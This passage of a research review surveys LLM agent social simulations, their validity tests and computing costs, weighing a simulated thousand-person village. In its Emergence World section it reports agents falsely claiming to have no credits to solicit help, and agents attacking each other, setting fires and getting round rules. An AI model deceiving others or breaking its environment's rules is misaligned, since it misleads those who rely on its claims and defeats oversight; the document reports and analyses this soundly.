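Simulating 25 agents for two days took several days and cost thousands of dollars, so simulating a whole city required spending far less on each agent. *OpenCity* (2024) simulated the daily activities of 10,000 agents in one-hour steps, whereas Smallville's agents planned in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It made the simulation 600 times more efficient, partly by grouping and condensing the agents' prompts to reduce the number of requests to the model.

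AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents, who travel, work and spend money in a realistic city. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it reaches this size by spreading the language model's work over many machines and controlling the agents' behaviour more strictly. The stricter control makes the results harder to interpret, because when rules determine more of what an agent does, researchers can learn less from its behaviour about what the model would have done by itself.

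*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached a million agents with a much simpler kind of world. Its agents are users of a simulated X or Reddit, so they don't need houses, jobs or meals. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the large runs showed familiar group behaviour, including the spread of misinformation, polarisation and herd effects. OASIS leaves some agents inactive to save computing, which is reasonable for a social network because many real users are silent at any given moment. This would work less well for a village, where people who aren't talking to anybody still have to cook, work and notice what their neighbours are doing.

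Other researchers have kept the town small and tried to improve its inhabitants. *Sentipolis* (2026) gives 25 agents emotions, represented as three numbers for pleasure, arousal and dominance. A feeling fades by half every two hours. Each run covers 12 simulated hours in 20-minute steps. For comparison, the study also runs the original Generative Agents design with newer models, including GPT-5.2. Smallville was therefore still a standard point of comparison nearly three years later, and better models had not made long simulations routine.

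### Ten years in Agentopia

Agentopia simulated its 100 agents for a decade, by far the longest span in these experiments. Luo notes that its main runs used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the model in his small version. The long span therefore did not depend on using a tiny model, although the coarse time steps described earlier greatly reduced the computation required.

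Agentopia also assigns "life rewards" to the lives it simulates, so researchers can select the more successful ones and use their records to train better role-playing models. This begins to blur the distinction between using ready-made agents and raising agents inside the world, although the training still starts from a ready-made model.

In *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth*, Agentopia's developers acknowledge several limitations. The agents take turns instead of perceiving events as they happen. They still make things up, and the world's numbers are difficult to match to those of a real society. All the social feedback an agent gets comes from other AI models, so a mistaken idea of how people behave could go uncorrected for the full ten years.

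The same work also describes a problem called context-locking. An agent's memories, its current state and a summary of past events all go into the model's input, and together they push the agent towards more of the same behaviour. This may explain the repeated diary-like entries in Luo's version, though his much smaller model could also be the cause. Either way, the length of a simulated life does not measure how much the agent developed. For the village, it would be useful to know whether an agent in its tenth year does anything that it could not have done in its second.

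### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World gives its agents much more to do in a day than Smallville did. Smallville's harness chose memories for its agents, but these agents have to look things up themselves. They can consult a log of events, a diary they write, and a record of their dealings with each of the other agents, including trust and conflict. About 30 tools are always available, and others appear when they seem relevant or when the agent is in the right place. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and the others can also vote to remove it.

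Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds of ten agents each. The roles, rules and starting resources were identical, and only the language models differed:

- With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived, and they committed no violence, theft or arson. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution.
- With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten also survived, but crimes accumulated steadily for the whole fifteen days.
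- With Grok 4.1 Fast, the agents attacked one another and set fire to buildings. All of them were dead within four days.
- With GPT-5-mini, there was little violence, but the agents failed to coordinate and never voted. They all died too.
- In a world that mixed the four models, three agents survived.

Some agents in the peaceful Claude world told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, although the ledger showed that they still had some. A count of physical crimes alone would have missed these false claims, of which Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18, more than in any other world.

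An agent's behaviour also depended on which other agents it lived with. About 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions broke the rules when they lived only with each other, compared with 0.4 percent in the mixed world. Developers who test one agent at a time could therefore misjudge how it will behave among others.

The figures come from one representative run for each world, although repeated runs had the same general outcomes. The two extinctions show that an agent can write fluently and still fail to keep itself alive. They do not show that language-model agents in general cannot survive for two weeks, because Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models for an experiment of this length. The village would have to last almost 500 times as long as those two weeks.

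The agents showed some signs of developing a culture. In the mixed world, the two Claude agents wrote research articles that cited earlier ones by agents in the same world. One of these Claude agents also recorded predictions to check later and built a monument to the dead out of 47 bricks. But the agents did little to expand their abilities. They could write new tools and add them to the world by vote, yet agents across the five worlds produced only two, and no more than a couple of agents used either one.

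In the mixed world, the survivors also approved a proposal to create a new companion called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, even publishing a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The agents could plan a shared project at length without noticing that its essential step had not happened, a serious weakness if they are meant to run a village.

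### Billions of personas

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing products on simulated users, has the largest nominal population, with 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive. Each persona consists of answers to up to 1,290 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, language, work, temperament and hobbies.

For most personas, a program draws the answers one at a time, with odds that depend on the answers already drawn. For example, a North American whose first language is English will probably get "native" for English proficiency and cannot get "none". Far fewer personas come from real people's biographies, product reviews and survey responses. The researchers have released about a million of the 8.3 billion personas, and three-fifths of those released are based on real people.

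The coded answers for the whole population take up about 5.4 terabytes, or 645 bytes per persona, and would fit on one large hard drive. A persona does nothing until somebody pairs it with a language model and gives it a task, such as answering a survey, talking to a chatbot or using a website or app. Li, Hao and colleagues did this 18,189 times. Even if they had used a different persona each time, that would be only about one in 456,000.

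The personas also do not interact, because each trial runs separately and shares no information with the others. The developers deliberately left out multi-agent simulation. MatrAIx is therefore closer to a very large panel of survey respondents than to a society.

Agents used for product testing should act in line with their personas. The researchers tested this with ten traits across surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. For each combination of trait and setting, they used five personas with the trait and five with its opposite, for a total of 400 trials. The agents behaved as described in 366 of them, or 91.5 percent.

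The traits were mostly matters of style, including humour, politeness, emoji use and how much to comment computer code. Claude Opus 4.8 both played the personas and judged whether it had succeeded. When GPT-5.6 played them, it succeeded about 79 percent of the time. A persona can't always override a model's habits. GPT-5.6 failed every time the persona called for a long-winded answer, and none of the five Claude agents that were supposed to be impolite in an app managed it.

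The choice of model had an even larger effect on some decisions. On one product page, the share of agents who chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 percent, depending on which of three models played the same group of personas. Billions of different descriptions may thus produce much less variety than their number suggests, because the same model makes all the decisions. (How well such decisions match those of real people is a separate matter.)

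### Twelve million households in four hours

In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong created 500 million household personas, each with 36 pieces of information about matters such as family, income, spending and debt. They selected 12 million of these households for a simulation of borrowing.

Each household wants to buy something for 20,000 yuan. It can postpone the purchase, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. A language model makes this one choice, and ordinary accounting code then calculates the household's cash, spending and debt for the next twelve months. The researchers also ran the simulation with a price of 30,000 yuan and a correspondingly higher credit limit. The loans last 24 months, but the simulation covers only the first year.

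The run produced 24 million choices and 288 million monthly account records in just under four hours on 14 data-centre graphics chips. It was this fast partly because the model has only 421 million parameters and scores the available options from the household's description without generating text.

On average, households spent 2,891 yuan more on purchases when the price and credit limit were higher. Younger households accounted for much of the increase. All 2,364,307 households whose decision-maker was 65 or older postponed the purchase in both versions. Li, Wang and colleagues say this pattern needs checking against real spending before anyone uses it for forecasts. It also shows that adding households does not necessarily add variety, since the single rule "wait if the decision-maker is 65 or older" would reproduce more than two million of these decisions.

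By a rough estimate, each household received about 4,000 FLOP/s of computing, more than ten orders of magnitude below the low end of Bostrom's range for a human brain, 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate assumes an input of about 160 tokens, the average in tests of the same model on survey questions. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a choice takes about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP, which is then spread over the simulated year.

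### What the headcounts leave out

The experiments differ so much that their headcounts measure different things. In the table below, a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Agents | Simulated time | Model calls per agent | Memory | Interaction | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 days | Many each day, total unknown | Everything perceived, plus reflections and plans | Conversations and shared events | Small town with usable objects |
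| AgentSociety | Over 10,000 | – | – | Lasting | Social relationships | City with travel, jobs and spending |
| OASIS | Up to 1 million | – | None for some actions | Lasting | Social media activity | Simulated X or Reddit |
| Agentopia | 100 | 10 years | – | Diaries, files and yearly profile changes | Contacts within one community | Fictional community with coarse time steps |
| Emergence World | 10 per world | 15 days | Unknown, but up to thousands of actions | Events, diaries and relationships | Talk, gifts, votes and violence | Over 40 places, over 120 tools, live news |
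| MatrAIx | 8.3 billion stored, 18,189 trials run | One task | Varies by task | None between trials | Only with the product | One survey, chatbot, website or app |
| S²-MAS | 12 million households | 12 months | 1 in each version | Household profile and accounts | None | Three options and a ledger |

The systems with the most agents have the least social interaction. Agents in MatrAIx and the borrowing simulation cannot make friends, break promises or hear rumours. The number of agents is useful to a market researcher who wants answers from many kinds of household. For forecasting simulated societies, it is more useful to count how many decisions each agent makes and how many of those respond to another agent's actions.

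In Emergence World's mixed world, the two Claude agents carried out 8,168 actions between them in fifteen days, or about 270 a day each, one every five minutes or so. In fifteen days at this pace, fewer than 6,000 agents would take as many actions as the 12 million households made choices. The comparison still makes the households look more impressive than they are, since a Claude agent uses a far larger model and can draw on memories of its earlier actions.

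At the same pace of 270 actions a day, a thousand agents would take about two billion actions over twenty years, roughly 80 times the number of choices in the borrowing simulation. That number alone does not make the village infeasible, but the order of the actions also matters. Villagers respond to each other, so the simulation has to work out what one has said or done before another can answer. The 12 million households, by contrast, can go through the model in any order because none of their choices affects another household.

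## Tests of whether simulated agents behave like people

Whether simulated agents must behave like real people depends on what the simulation is for. A finance ministry testing a tax on them would require it. Similar uses have already begun. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. According to the magazine Shaastra, a London company called Artificial Societies models real individuals and advises banks, consultants and media firms on how people may react to decisions and events. For these users, a simulated world becomes feasible only when someone can show that its agents behave like real people, which could be long after the computing is affordable.

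Whether agents behave like people matters much less to researchers who want to study AI agents themselves. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, where 27 agents with their own virtual computers and a group chat work for eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores or giving each other therapy. Nobody needs to check whether a human would have done the same, because the project studies the agents' own behaviour. A larger version would have to wait only for cheaper or more capable agents.

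### A thousand people and their copies

The best-known test compares agents with the specific people they represent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. To create each agent, the researchers gave a language model one person's whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered the same surveys, played the same economic games and took part in the same five experiments. The people repeated all of these tasks two weeks later.

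On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the agents gave the same answers as the people they were modelled on 68.85 percent of the time. In the second round, those people matched their own earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time. The well-known figure of 85 percent is the first number divided by the second, so it measures the agents' accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right.

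Random guessing would have scored about 27 percent, so part of the agents' score is luck. The agents closed about 77 percent of the gap between random guessing and a person's own consistency. The interviews clearly helped, since agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent on the scale where agents given interview transcripts scored 85. The agents given transcripts still scored 79 after the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each one.

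The agents did worse at predicting what people do with money. In games such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the interviews did not significantly reduce the average error. In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and found the same weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interviewed agents' choices were off by 0.28 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model tended to make the choices that would earn the most money, and giving it more information about the person did not correct this.

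The revised study also measured how the simulated population differed from the real one. Agents in the middle column had the person's interview and survey answers, except for answers to questions that duplicated the ones being tested.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
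| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The simulated Americans' opinions are too consistent, so knowing one makes it easier to guess the others than it would be for a real person. In the original study, the interview-based agents reproduced the four experimental effects found in the human participants and correctly showed no clear effect in the fifth experiment. But with Claude, even the best-informed agents typically exaggerated effects almost fivefold. A ministry could use such agents to learn which way people will respond to a tax and still be badly wrong about how much revenue it will raise.

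A more capable model does not necessarily reproduce the spread of human answers better. When the agents had only demographic information, the older GPT-4o narrowed the spread much less than Opus 5.5 did. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities therefore can't simply be reused as forecasts of when it will imitate humans faithfully.

Computing power may not be the main obstacle either. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that runs on a laptop and scores 84.3 percent on predicting the direction of differences between groups. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 82.9 and 80.9 percent, and an ordinary statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8 percent. Predicting no difference earns half a point, so a system that always did so would score 50 percent. However, the Claude models were more accurate than the laptop system on new questions.

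All these tests assess simulated people one at a time. None of the 1,052 agents had to maintain a friendship, pass on a rumour or deal with a neighbour's grudge. The simulation also skipped the two weeks between the human sessions, so the comparison does not test whether an agent still resembles the person it simulates as it accumulates experience. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population.

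### Fluent villagers, false village

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue from a review of 74 recent studies that realistic-sounding individuals do not guarantee a realistic society. They describe how a fault in individual agents could spread. If training has left a language model with a preference for agreement, each simulated villager built on that model gives way a little too readily. The others remember this and give way in turn, so the village settles disputes that would have split a real one. The fault would be hard to see in the transcripts, which would read like sensible people reaching a compromise.

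The researchers use the term Fluency Fallacy for people's tendency to trust a decision that comes with an articulate explanation, even if the decision makes no sense in the simulated world. This tendency could have skewed the believability rankings that Park and colleagues collected for Smallville. Taillandier and colleagues cite the false claims about credits in Emergence World as an example of words not matching the facts.

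They propose a way to measure the fallacy. Evaluators would rate how plausible each decision looks, and the researchers would check separately whether it was valid under the rules of the world:

fluency fallacy = 1 − AUC

AUC is the probability that evaluators rate a randomly chosen valid decision as more plausible than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 means that evaluators can't tell the two apart, and a lower value means that the agents' explanations mislead them.

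There is reasonable evidence for the first step of the argument, that faults in the model cause faults in individual agents. Taillandier and colleagues cite La Cava and Tagarelli, who found that training several open models to follow instructions and satisfy users narrowed their range of behaviour. Simulated members of groups that appear less often in English-language text, such as traditional rural communities outside the West, are especially likely to lose their group's distinctive ways of making decisions. Stronger instructions to stay in character can produce caricatures instead. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) makes a similar point, that agents tend to converge on the most probable responses.

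There is less direct evidence that faulty agents produce a faulty society. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that language models simulating who falls for misinformation gave too much weight to people's attitudes and neglected their social networks. This finding is about simulated individuals, but in a village, where news travels through friends and relatives, neglecting networks could matter more than getting anyone's opinions wrong.

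For the social level, Taillandier and colleagues mostly propose tests that others could run. One is an index of how much a population's variety has shrunk:

homogenisation = 1 − (variance now ÷ variance at the start)

The measure is 0 when the villagers differ as much as they did on the first day and 1 when they have all become the same. Repeating the simulation, the usual check for a fluke, would not reveal this kind of failure, because every run could produce the same wrong result and make it look more reliable.

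Another proposed test replaces the villagers with agents that choose at random, with the same overall frequencies as the originals, and ignore each other. If the village still produces the same patterns, the conversations contributed nothing to them. This is a demanding test for a simulation promoted on the basis that its agents talk, and it would cost very little to run.

### Losing character, keeping the peace

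Agents in a village simulated for twenty years would also have to stay distinct from one another. Taillandier and colleagues expect problems to develop in three stages. At first, the description in the model's input keeps an agent in character. Once the agent's history no longer fits in the input, the harness retrieves fragments that resemble the current situation, which may leave out a promise the agent should keep. Later, the agent works from summaries of summaries, and its personality may drift back to the model's default.

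One proposed test measures how long an agent takes to lose half its fidelity to its persona, but the proposal includes no values for this half-life. Existing figures can't supply them, because MatrAIx's adherence scores came from single tasks and Agentopia's ten years passed in coarse time steps. Social scientists would also need the personas to resemble real people, since an agent can stay perfectly faithful to a description that fits no one.

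Emergence World's fifteen-day simulations offer a little evidence on agreeableness. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that 98 percent of votes in the world populated by Claude agents were in favour. That looks too harmonious, although the agents might have proposed only what they expected to pass. Huxiu also reports that the GPT agents discussed plans for cooperation until they had all starved, within seven days.

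Other models in the same experiment were hardly agreeable at all, so societies of language models are not always excessively polite. Fortune (2026) quotes Emergence's researchers, who concluded that over long periods agents begin "exploring the boundaries of their environments" and sometimes get round the rules. Neither unanimous votes nor 183 crimes in four days would be typical of a human village. Researchers could mix models to get an intermediate level of conflict, but they would be choosing the result in advance unless they based the mixture on data from real communities.

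### What the builders say

Supporters of these simulations accept much of the criticism. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists five problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, poor generalisation to new situations, and "alienness", where a model gives accurate-looking answers for reasons unlike a person's. It says all five can be addressed. For example, interviews could restore some diversity, and reducing the influence of instruction training could make agents less eager to please. For now, it recommends cautious use in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms.

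Taillandier and colleagues also allow exploratory use, provided that a pattern holds across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models, and leads to a testable prediction about real people. They object to using unmodified models for precise forecasts, such as election results. The remaining disagreement is over how far the faults can be fixed, and they leave open whether the limits apply to language models in general or only to current ones.

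Park and colleagues' revised study provides the best evidence for the optimists. Across eight measures of distortion, adding interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between agents based on demographics and real people. Training a smaller open model on the participants' own responses closed 69 percent. Collecting such data for a village need not be expensive. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so payments for a thousand villagers based on real people would total about $60,000.

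But the trained model's results on the economic games show that an average can be misleading. Its error of 0.24 was smaller than the other agents', partly because it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. It also contributed too generously where the untrained model had put too much weight on maximising its earnings. A simulated village with the right average generosity but no misers would be useless for studying how people deal with misers.

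Better data on behaviour might help. Joon Sung Park told Latent Space that his company, Simile, uses long interviews along with observational and transaction data. According to Briefly's *The first 'AI societies' are taking shape*, Simile has raised 100 million dollars to model human behaviour "in any situation". In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park describes current frontier models as rational and superhuman at problems with right answers, and sees a chance to make a "first crack at building the simulation". He eventually plans to simulate everyone on Earth, but does not claim to have validated a simulation of a whole society yet.

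### Putting the model on a leash

A different remedy is to let the language model decide less. Taillandier and colleagues sketch a simulation of farmers during a drought, in which ordinary code keeps track of soil moisture, debts and legal limits on water. For each farmer, a small language model supplies three scores between 0 and 1: how attractive irrigation looks, what the neighbours' behaviour encourages, and how able the farmer feels to manage it. An explicit formula combines them:

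intention = (w₁ × attitude) + (w₂ × social norms) + (w₃ × perceived control)

The weights add up to 1. The program multiplies the intention by the amount of water the crop needs, then reduces the result if it exceeds the legal limit or what is left in the pond. Researchers can check the three scores against surveys of farmers and the total water use against meter readings. If the simulation goes wrong, they may be able to find out which part is responsible.

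An excellent model of groundwater may make guesses about farmers seem more credible, a danger the researchers call physics washing. Accurate hydrology doesn't show whether the farmers would obey a water ban. The remedy also restricts what the simulation can reveal, because no simulated farmer will sell the farm or organise a protest unless the program allows it.

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that most simulations are fundamentally limited because they give agents fixed tasks in a closed world and score them on a few narrow measures. Researchers can use these simulations to study how well agents cooperate under a set of rules, but can learn little from them about how a society changes its rules, forms new coalitions or loses faith in its institutions. For example, if a market is written into a simulated village's code, researchers can watch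 prices rise and fall, but they can't study how a market forms or why people abandon one unless the villagers are able to do without it.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose simulations in which scenarios keep changing, agents and environments reshape each other, and agents use memory and reasoning to adapt. The villagers' actions would change their environment, which would in turn change their roles, goals and values, and so how they act next.

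They are surely right that a world can't show changes it has no room for, but they offer no experiment showing that more room leads to social change. Emergence World's agents were free to add tools to their world and hardly did so. Freedom to change the world evidently isn't enough unless agents are inclined and able to use it.

Chen and colleagues also welcome unpredictability, while Taillandier and colleagues want the same broad pattern to appear when researchers repeat a run. A researcher studying how institutions might arise could learn from a single surprising simulated village, as historians do from single countries, but the finance ministry would need to know how often the surprise occurs across runs.

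### Moltbook, where nobody designed the society

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a live website modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Their owners give them instructions and then rarely intervene. The agents need not be playing human characters, so differences from human behaviour don't count as errors as they would in a simulated survey.

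In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) first studied twelve days of activity, comprising 369,209 posts and about 3 million comments from some 46,000 active agents. The agents behaved like a human crowd in many respects. A few posts attracted very large discussions while most attracted little, in proportions close to those on Reddit. Attention also faded much as it does among people, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

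Voting on Moltbook differed from voting on human Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grew in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.78, so such a discussion got only about six times as many. When De Marzo and Garcia extended the study to eight months and 184,909 active agents, the exponent was 0.79. They ruled out several explanations, including hidden disapproval, because downvotes made up only 0.31 percent of votes. Some early similarities to human behaviour did not last, including the exact pattern in the number of comments per post.

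The resemblance is weaker in individual exchanges. In the first twelve days, 69.5 percent of sampled posts had only direct replies, with no discussion among the commenters. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study in which researchers at the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence examined nearly 39,000 authors. They found that agents did not move towards the kind of post that earned upvotes or the content of posts they had commented on, and that the most active agents changed least.

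Moltbook reproduces several statistics of a human crowd, but with little of the mutual influence that holds a human community together. This is good evidence for the warning that a plausible overall pattern can have the wrong causes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human social life or a different kind of social behaviour. The agents' schedule may partly explain the lack of influence, since they typically wake at intervals of four hours or more, look through the site and go dormant. People who visited a forum on that schedule might not have long conversations either.

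Another difficulty is that some of the "agents" were people. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 humans controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, and the site could not verify that an agent was acting by itself. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, but a person who tells it to post will disrupt them. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length, then classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

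Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six kinds of viral post, including claims of consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

A security breach provided a check on the method, because it took the site offline for 44 hours and every agent then needed its owner's help to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent had irregular rhythms, as Li would expect if people were closely involved with them. But an owner who promptly reconnects an agent isn't necessarily writing its posts, and an owner can also dictate what an agent posts while leaving it on a regular schedule. The percentages are therefore better evidence that human influence was common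 than of how common it was.

De Marzo and Garcia argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed most of the individual interactions. This is compatible with Li's findings, because a few people could have started the episodes that made headlines while ordinary agents wrote most of the posts. Spam also distorts the eight-month data, in which fewer than 1 percent of posts held about half of the stored comments because bots had flooded them. The researchers had to exclude those posts before looking for social patterns.

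A closed village would keep out spammers and people posing as agents, and its owner could record everything the agents saw and did. But the owner would have to pay to run all the agents, whereas Moltbook spreads that cost over thousands of people who bring their own.

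## Measured costs of running many agents

The owner of a closed village would pay mainly for calls to a language model, so the bill depends on how many calls the villagers make and how much text the model reads and writes each time. A simulation can become ten times as expensive without taking much longer to run.

### One agent, one decision

When a villager reaches a decision point, the model first processes the input that the harness has assembled, including any memories retrieved for her. This stage, called prefill, is fairly fast because the model can process many input tokens at once. The next stage, decoding, is slower because the model generates its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Ordinary code then carries out the action, and the villager doesn't need the model again until her next decision.

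As the model processes an input, it keeps intermediate results for every token in the graphics chip's memory. If the next input begins with the same text, the model can reuse these stored results, called a prefix cache, and process only the new part. A villager's persona and the rules of her world rarely change, so a well-designed harness puts them at the start of every input.

If all agents are equally busy, the number of model calls and the record of what everyone has done both grow in proportion to the population. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for building simulations out of language-model agents, gives the size of a complete record as M × N × R tokens, where M is the average length of a response, N the number of agents and R the number of rounds. Rereading that much text takes far more computation than storing it. If an agent rereads its whole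 history before every decision, the total reading grows with the square of its lifespan, because a longer life has more decisions and more history behind each one.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a conversation. Each line takes a call, and the input for that call has to include what the speakers have said so far. For a conversation of k lines, each m tokens long:

text reread = m × k × (k − 1) ÷ 2

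If each line is 50 tokens, the model rereads 9,500 tokens over a 20-line conversation and 39,000 over a 40-line one.

The number of conversations need not grow faster than the population. A thousand villagers form 499,500 possible pairs, compared with 300 in Smallville, but each villager still has limited time to talk each day. In a public meeting where everyone speaks once and listens to everyone else, however, the total amount of listening grows roughly with the square of attendance. Counting each remark once per listener, ten people hear 90 remarks in total and a thousand people hear 999,000.

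### Why the wait can stay the same

Kuroki and colleagues also give a formula for the running time of a simulation:

runtime ≈ T × N × R ÷ P

T is the average time for one call and P is the number of calls that run at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each make one six-second call in each of ten rounds. If the calls run one at a time, the simulation takes 100 minutes. If all the agents in a round can call the model at once, it takes one minute. When P equals N, they cancel out and the runtime is T × R, however many agents there are.

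The researchers tested this with a simulated stock market, using GPT-5 through OpenAI's paid service. In each run, the agents decided on loans, traded, predicted the next day's prices and reported on what they had done. A run took 7 minutes 53 seconds with 50 agents, 7 minutes 59 seconds with 100, and 9 minutes 9 seconds with 500. Going from 50 to 500 agents added only 16 percent to the run time, but it required about ten times as many calls, and the customer pays for each one. The run time rose so little because OpenAI's data centres had the capacity to answer hundreds of agents at once. Kuroki and colleagues note that the provider's rate limit caps how many calls a customer can run in parallel.

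Someone who owns a fixed number of chips gets a very different result. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated workers who choose their hours and a planner who sets their taxes. Most of their experiments had up to 100 workers, but they also measured the speed with up to 1,000, using an 8-billion-parameter model on eight graphics chips.

| Workers | Actions per second | Full steps per second | Seconds per step |
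|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.82 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 19.27 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 24.57 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 53.62 | 0.05 | 20 |

The chips processed 15 times as many actions per second with 1,000 workers as with three, because larger populations made better use of them. But there were 333 times as many workers, so a full step, in which every worker acts once, took over 20 times as long. A population of 100 workers already used most of the spare capacity, and a further tenfold increase only about doubled the number of actions per second.

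The village of a thousand is the same size as the largest of these populations. If each villager makes a decision every 15 minutes, a year has 35,040 rounds and 35 million decisions. At 53.62 decisions a second, the eight chips would need 7.6 days to simulate one year and five months to simulate twenty. The villagers would be very simple, though, because a worker in this experiment only picks a number of hours.

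More hardware shortens the wait only up to a point, because the rounds have to run in order. Even if all thousand villagers can call the model at once, a simulated year takes two days at five seconds per call and 24 days at one minute per call. Twenty simulated years at one minute per call would take 16 months. If the villagers exchange ten lines of conversation every simulated quarter-hour, these times grow tenfold, because each line depends on the one before it. To go faster still, the owner needs a faster model or a coarser simulation. One of the economic simulations that Kuroki and colleagues ran covered twenty years in 240 rounds, because its 100 agents made decisions once a month.

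### A city that can't afford to think

In *GenWorld*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic version of Higashihiroshima, Japan, with 196,608 residents in households that match the census and live in real buildings. They calculated that if a language model made every decision for 200,000 residents, at 96 decisions per resident per day (one every 15 minutes), each simulated day would need 19.2 million calls. They give 0.5 to 2 seconds as the typical time for a call to a small model on local hardware. At that speed, making one call at a time would take roughly 110 to 440 days for each simulated day.

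By coincidence, running the city in real time would also take about 110 to 440 parallel calls, based on the same figures. A well-equipped laboratory could manage that, but simulating twenty years in one year would take twenty times as much capacity.

GenWorld avoids the problem by querying the language model before the simulation starts. It sorts residents and situations into coarse categories. For each combination, the model scores every permitted option from 0 to 10, and repeats this 10 to 30 times. A program averages the scores, converts them into probabilities and stores them in a table. When a resident has to choose during the simulation, the program looks up the matching row and draws an option at random according to those probabilities. A lookup takes about half a millionth of a second on a desktop processor, so 19.2 million of them would take around ten seconds, not counting the time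 to update the city.

However, the resident's choices no longer come from reasoning about her own situation. If she quarrelled with her neighbour this morning and the table has no category for quarrels, she will behave like everyone else of her type. Li and colleagues generated social networks for the city but did not use them in their experiments. They also have not measured how closely the choices in the table match what the model would produce if queried again.

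One of their tests shows how rigid the result can be. They sounded an alarm at 15:00 in a simulation of 1,000 residents, which triggered a rule-based emergency response. All 1,000 were at home at that moment, and they spent 37.5 percent of the day on the emergency return, exactly the nine hours from the alarm to midnight. Nobody ignored the warning or went to fetch a child from school. The researchers present this as a test of the software, not a prediction of how people evacuate.

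### Thinking for a group, or only when something happens

A simulation can also keep using the model but let many agents share its answers. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which a large population shares a few "archetypes", each with its own way of deciding. If the thousand villagers shared 50 archetypes, their 96,000 daily decisions would need only 4,800 calls. OpenCity groups its agents' prompts for the same reason. Sharing makes individuals less varied and less able to adapt during the run. Nurses can reasonably share a decision about how to travel to work, but not one about whether to forgive a debt owed to only one of them. As a village runs longer, its people's histories differ more, so they can share fewer decisions.

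Another approach is to call the model only for decisions that seem to need thought. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) simulates people caught near a fire. An alarm, visible smoke or a message from a colleague prompts the model to choose a goal, such as leaving or going home for a pet. The model also chooses which street to take. An ordinary path-finding program then calculates the individual steps without using any tokens.

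This preserves more of a person's character than GenWorld's table does. For example, an agent with little trust in the authorities may ignore an early text message and leave only when the smoke gets close. But the agents reconsider their goals only when one of the listed events occurs, so a villager built this way could not decide to leave her husband on a day when none of those events happened.

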